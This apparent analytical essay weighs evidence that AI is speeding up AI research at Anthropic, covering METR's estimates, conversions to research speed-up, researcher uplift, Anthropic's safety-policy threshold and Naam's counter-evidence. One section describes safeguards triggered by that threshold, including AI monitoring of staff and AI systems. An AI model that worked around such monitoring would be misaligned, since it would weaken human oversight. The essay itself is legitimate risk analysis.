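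A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart at first. On METR's chart the index was rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. After three months, the two trends are only 3.5 points apart, and one unusually large model could account for that. After a year they are 14 points apart, so anyone who relies on the index will recognise an acceleration months after it begins.

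METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast host's account of the findings, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

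Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders still have the least evidence for the most important claim. METR took no payment and acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

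### Converting between the quantities

METR's figure of about 2 is close to AI 2027's 1.9, but METR measured capability growth, while AI 2027 described a research speed-up. Converting one into the other takes two steps.

Models improve because companies use more compute and because they find better methods. If f is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, and capability growth rises by a factor A while compute grows as before, then methods must be improving faster by a factor

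S = 1 + (A − 1)/f

With A = 2 and f between a half and two-thirds, S is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra (2026) reached the same range in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

This factor includes improvements that had nothing to do with AI's help. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, then without AI methods would still be improving 1 + 0.2(S − 1) times as fast as before. Dividing S by that gives the research speed-up as AI 2027's writers defined it. (This ignores whatever help AI gave before October 2025.)

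| Capability growth compared with before | Methods improve faster by | Research speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 1.9–2.1 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 2.5–2.8 |

By METR's central estimate, AI 2027's figure of 1.9 was almost exactly right, though about two months early. thezvi puts the world several months ahead of the scenario. Either could be correct, because the range in the table runs from 1.3 to 2.8 and the table covers only one company.

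Researcher uplift has to be larger still, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra used a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments don't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in methods. She rounded that gain to between 2 and 3, which gave an uplift of 4 to 9. She then raised her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

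The result depends heavily on how much labour matters. If labour has a weight of λ, the required uplift is S^(1/λ). For S = 2.5, that gives 3.7 with a weight of 0.7, 6.3 with a weight of 0.5, and 21 with a weight of 0.3. Cotra's 10 is therefore a rough guess, as she acknowledges.

She finds some support in Anthropic's staff, who by October put their uplift from the best internal model at about 12. That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on Slack. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's benefit by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce 12 to 8, but nobody knows how large the error is for people who manage teams of AI agents.

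### When did Anthropic cross its threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what would normally have taken two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes this definition and sets out further conditions for the second route. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

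This baseline is stricter than METR's, which was Anthropic's average pace over about a year and a half. METR's finding of roughly 2 therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Over a few months in 2026, the official position changed quickly:

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it might recognise an acceleration only after it has happened |
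| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened to it once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, does not meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall pace |

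The public version of the August report was worded more confidently than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as calling it "plausible" that the acceleration exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold at that point.

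If it had, the announcement came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, a company makes nearly eight months of its former progress in that time. The words "observe or expect" in the policy are meant to prevent such delays, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. Acting on expectations is sensible, but it makes the threshold depend on a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

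Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company can verify either measure. It also points out that Anthropic had told investors on 26 October about a delay of more than a month, two weeks before announcing that it had met the threshold. Crossing the threshold therefore can't have prompted the delay.

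### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Naam, who used data on how people inside OpenAI and Google work with AI. He finds that the tasks models can complete in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% time horizon on such work grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. He concludes that the best-known forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

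His figures are compatible with a research speed-up of about 2. A time horizon measures what an agent can finish alone, while Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting them. People can divide a long project into short pieces and hand over the ones that AI does well. If such pieces take up 60% of a researcher's hours, and instructing the AI and checking its work takes a tenth of that time, her total time falls to 46% of what it was, a speed-up of about 2.2.

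But in this example her uplift can never exceed 2.5, however good AI becomes at short pieces, because the other 40% of her work still takes as long as before. To raise that limit, AI has to take over the longer and vaguer parts, where Naam finds it weak. His evidence therefore does little to challenge METR's estimate for October, but it is a good reason to doubt that the acceleration will keep compounding. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, having changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information.

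An uplift of 12 is much harder to reconcile with Naam's figures. For a researcher to do the same work in a twelfth of the time, AI would have to help with at least 92% of her hours. Anthropic's unreleased models may be far better than those in Naam's data. If they aren't, either the staff are exaggerating or Cotra's assumptions are wrong, and the public evidence can't show which.

### How much of the evidence is shared?

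AI 2027 seems to have come closest to the right number, but its writers lacked evidence that would have persuaded a sceptic, and ten months later they thought events were running behind the scenario. Forecasters who relied on public data were more cautious and missed most of the acceleration. METR's early-warning work identified the right gap in Anthropic's argument in May and produced the best measurement in November, when the acceleration had been under way for up to a year.

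The three methods were also less independent than they look. AI 2027 used METR's time horizons in its research on timelines. Forecasters extended METR's chart of those time horizons, and a large expert panel answered questions about it. Naam points out that many other well-known charts of AI progress also use METR's data or its way of measuring. If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is, the scenarios, forecasts and alarms that depend on them will all be wrong in the same direction.

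AECI draws on more tests but shares this weakness, because it also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. If Anthropic trained its models more heavily on such tasks after October 2025, the index would have risen faster even if the models had improved no faster at anything else. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that the index has sometimes understated gains in real use.

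The people overlap as well. Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors, is now at METR. Greenblatt helped with the modelling in her November post, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI 2027 commented on it. It is normal for experts in a small field to consult one another, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that the AI Futures Project and others moved their forecasts earlier in response to the METR report. He thinks there is slightly less than an even chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he presents this as lower than the project's own estimate.

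A reader who counts each of these revisions as new evidence will become far too confident. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research is accelerating dangerously, and that METR's report is four times as likely to appear if it is as if it isn't. The report should raise her estimate to 50%. If she then reads a forecast and a scenario that were revised only because of that report, her estimate should stay at 50%, but it will rise to 94% if she treats each as new evidence of the same strength.

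She would learn more from a second inspection, at OpenAI or Google, by a team that measured real research projects instead of benchmark scores. Going by Naam's figures, that team might find a smaller effect. If it also found that progress had doubled, the result would be much harder to attribute to METR's tests or to something specific to Anthropic.
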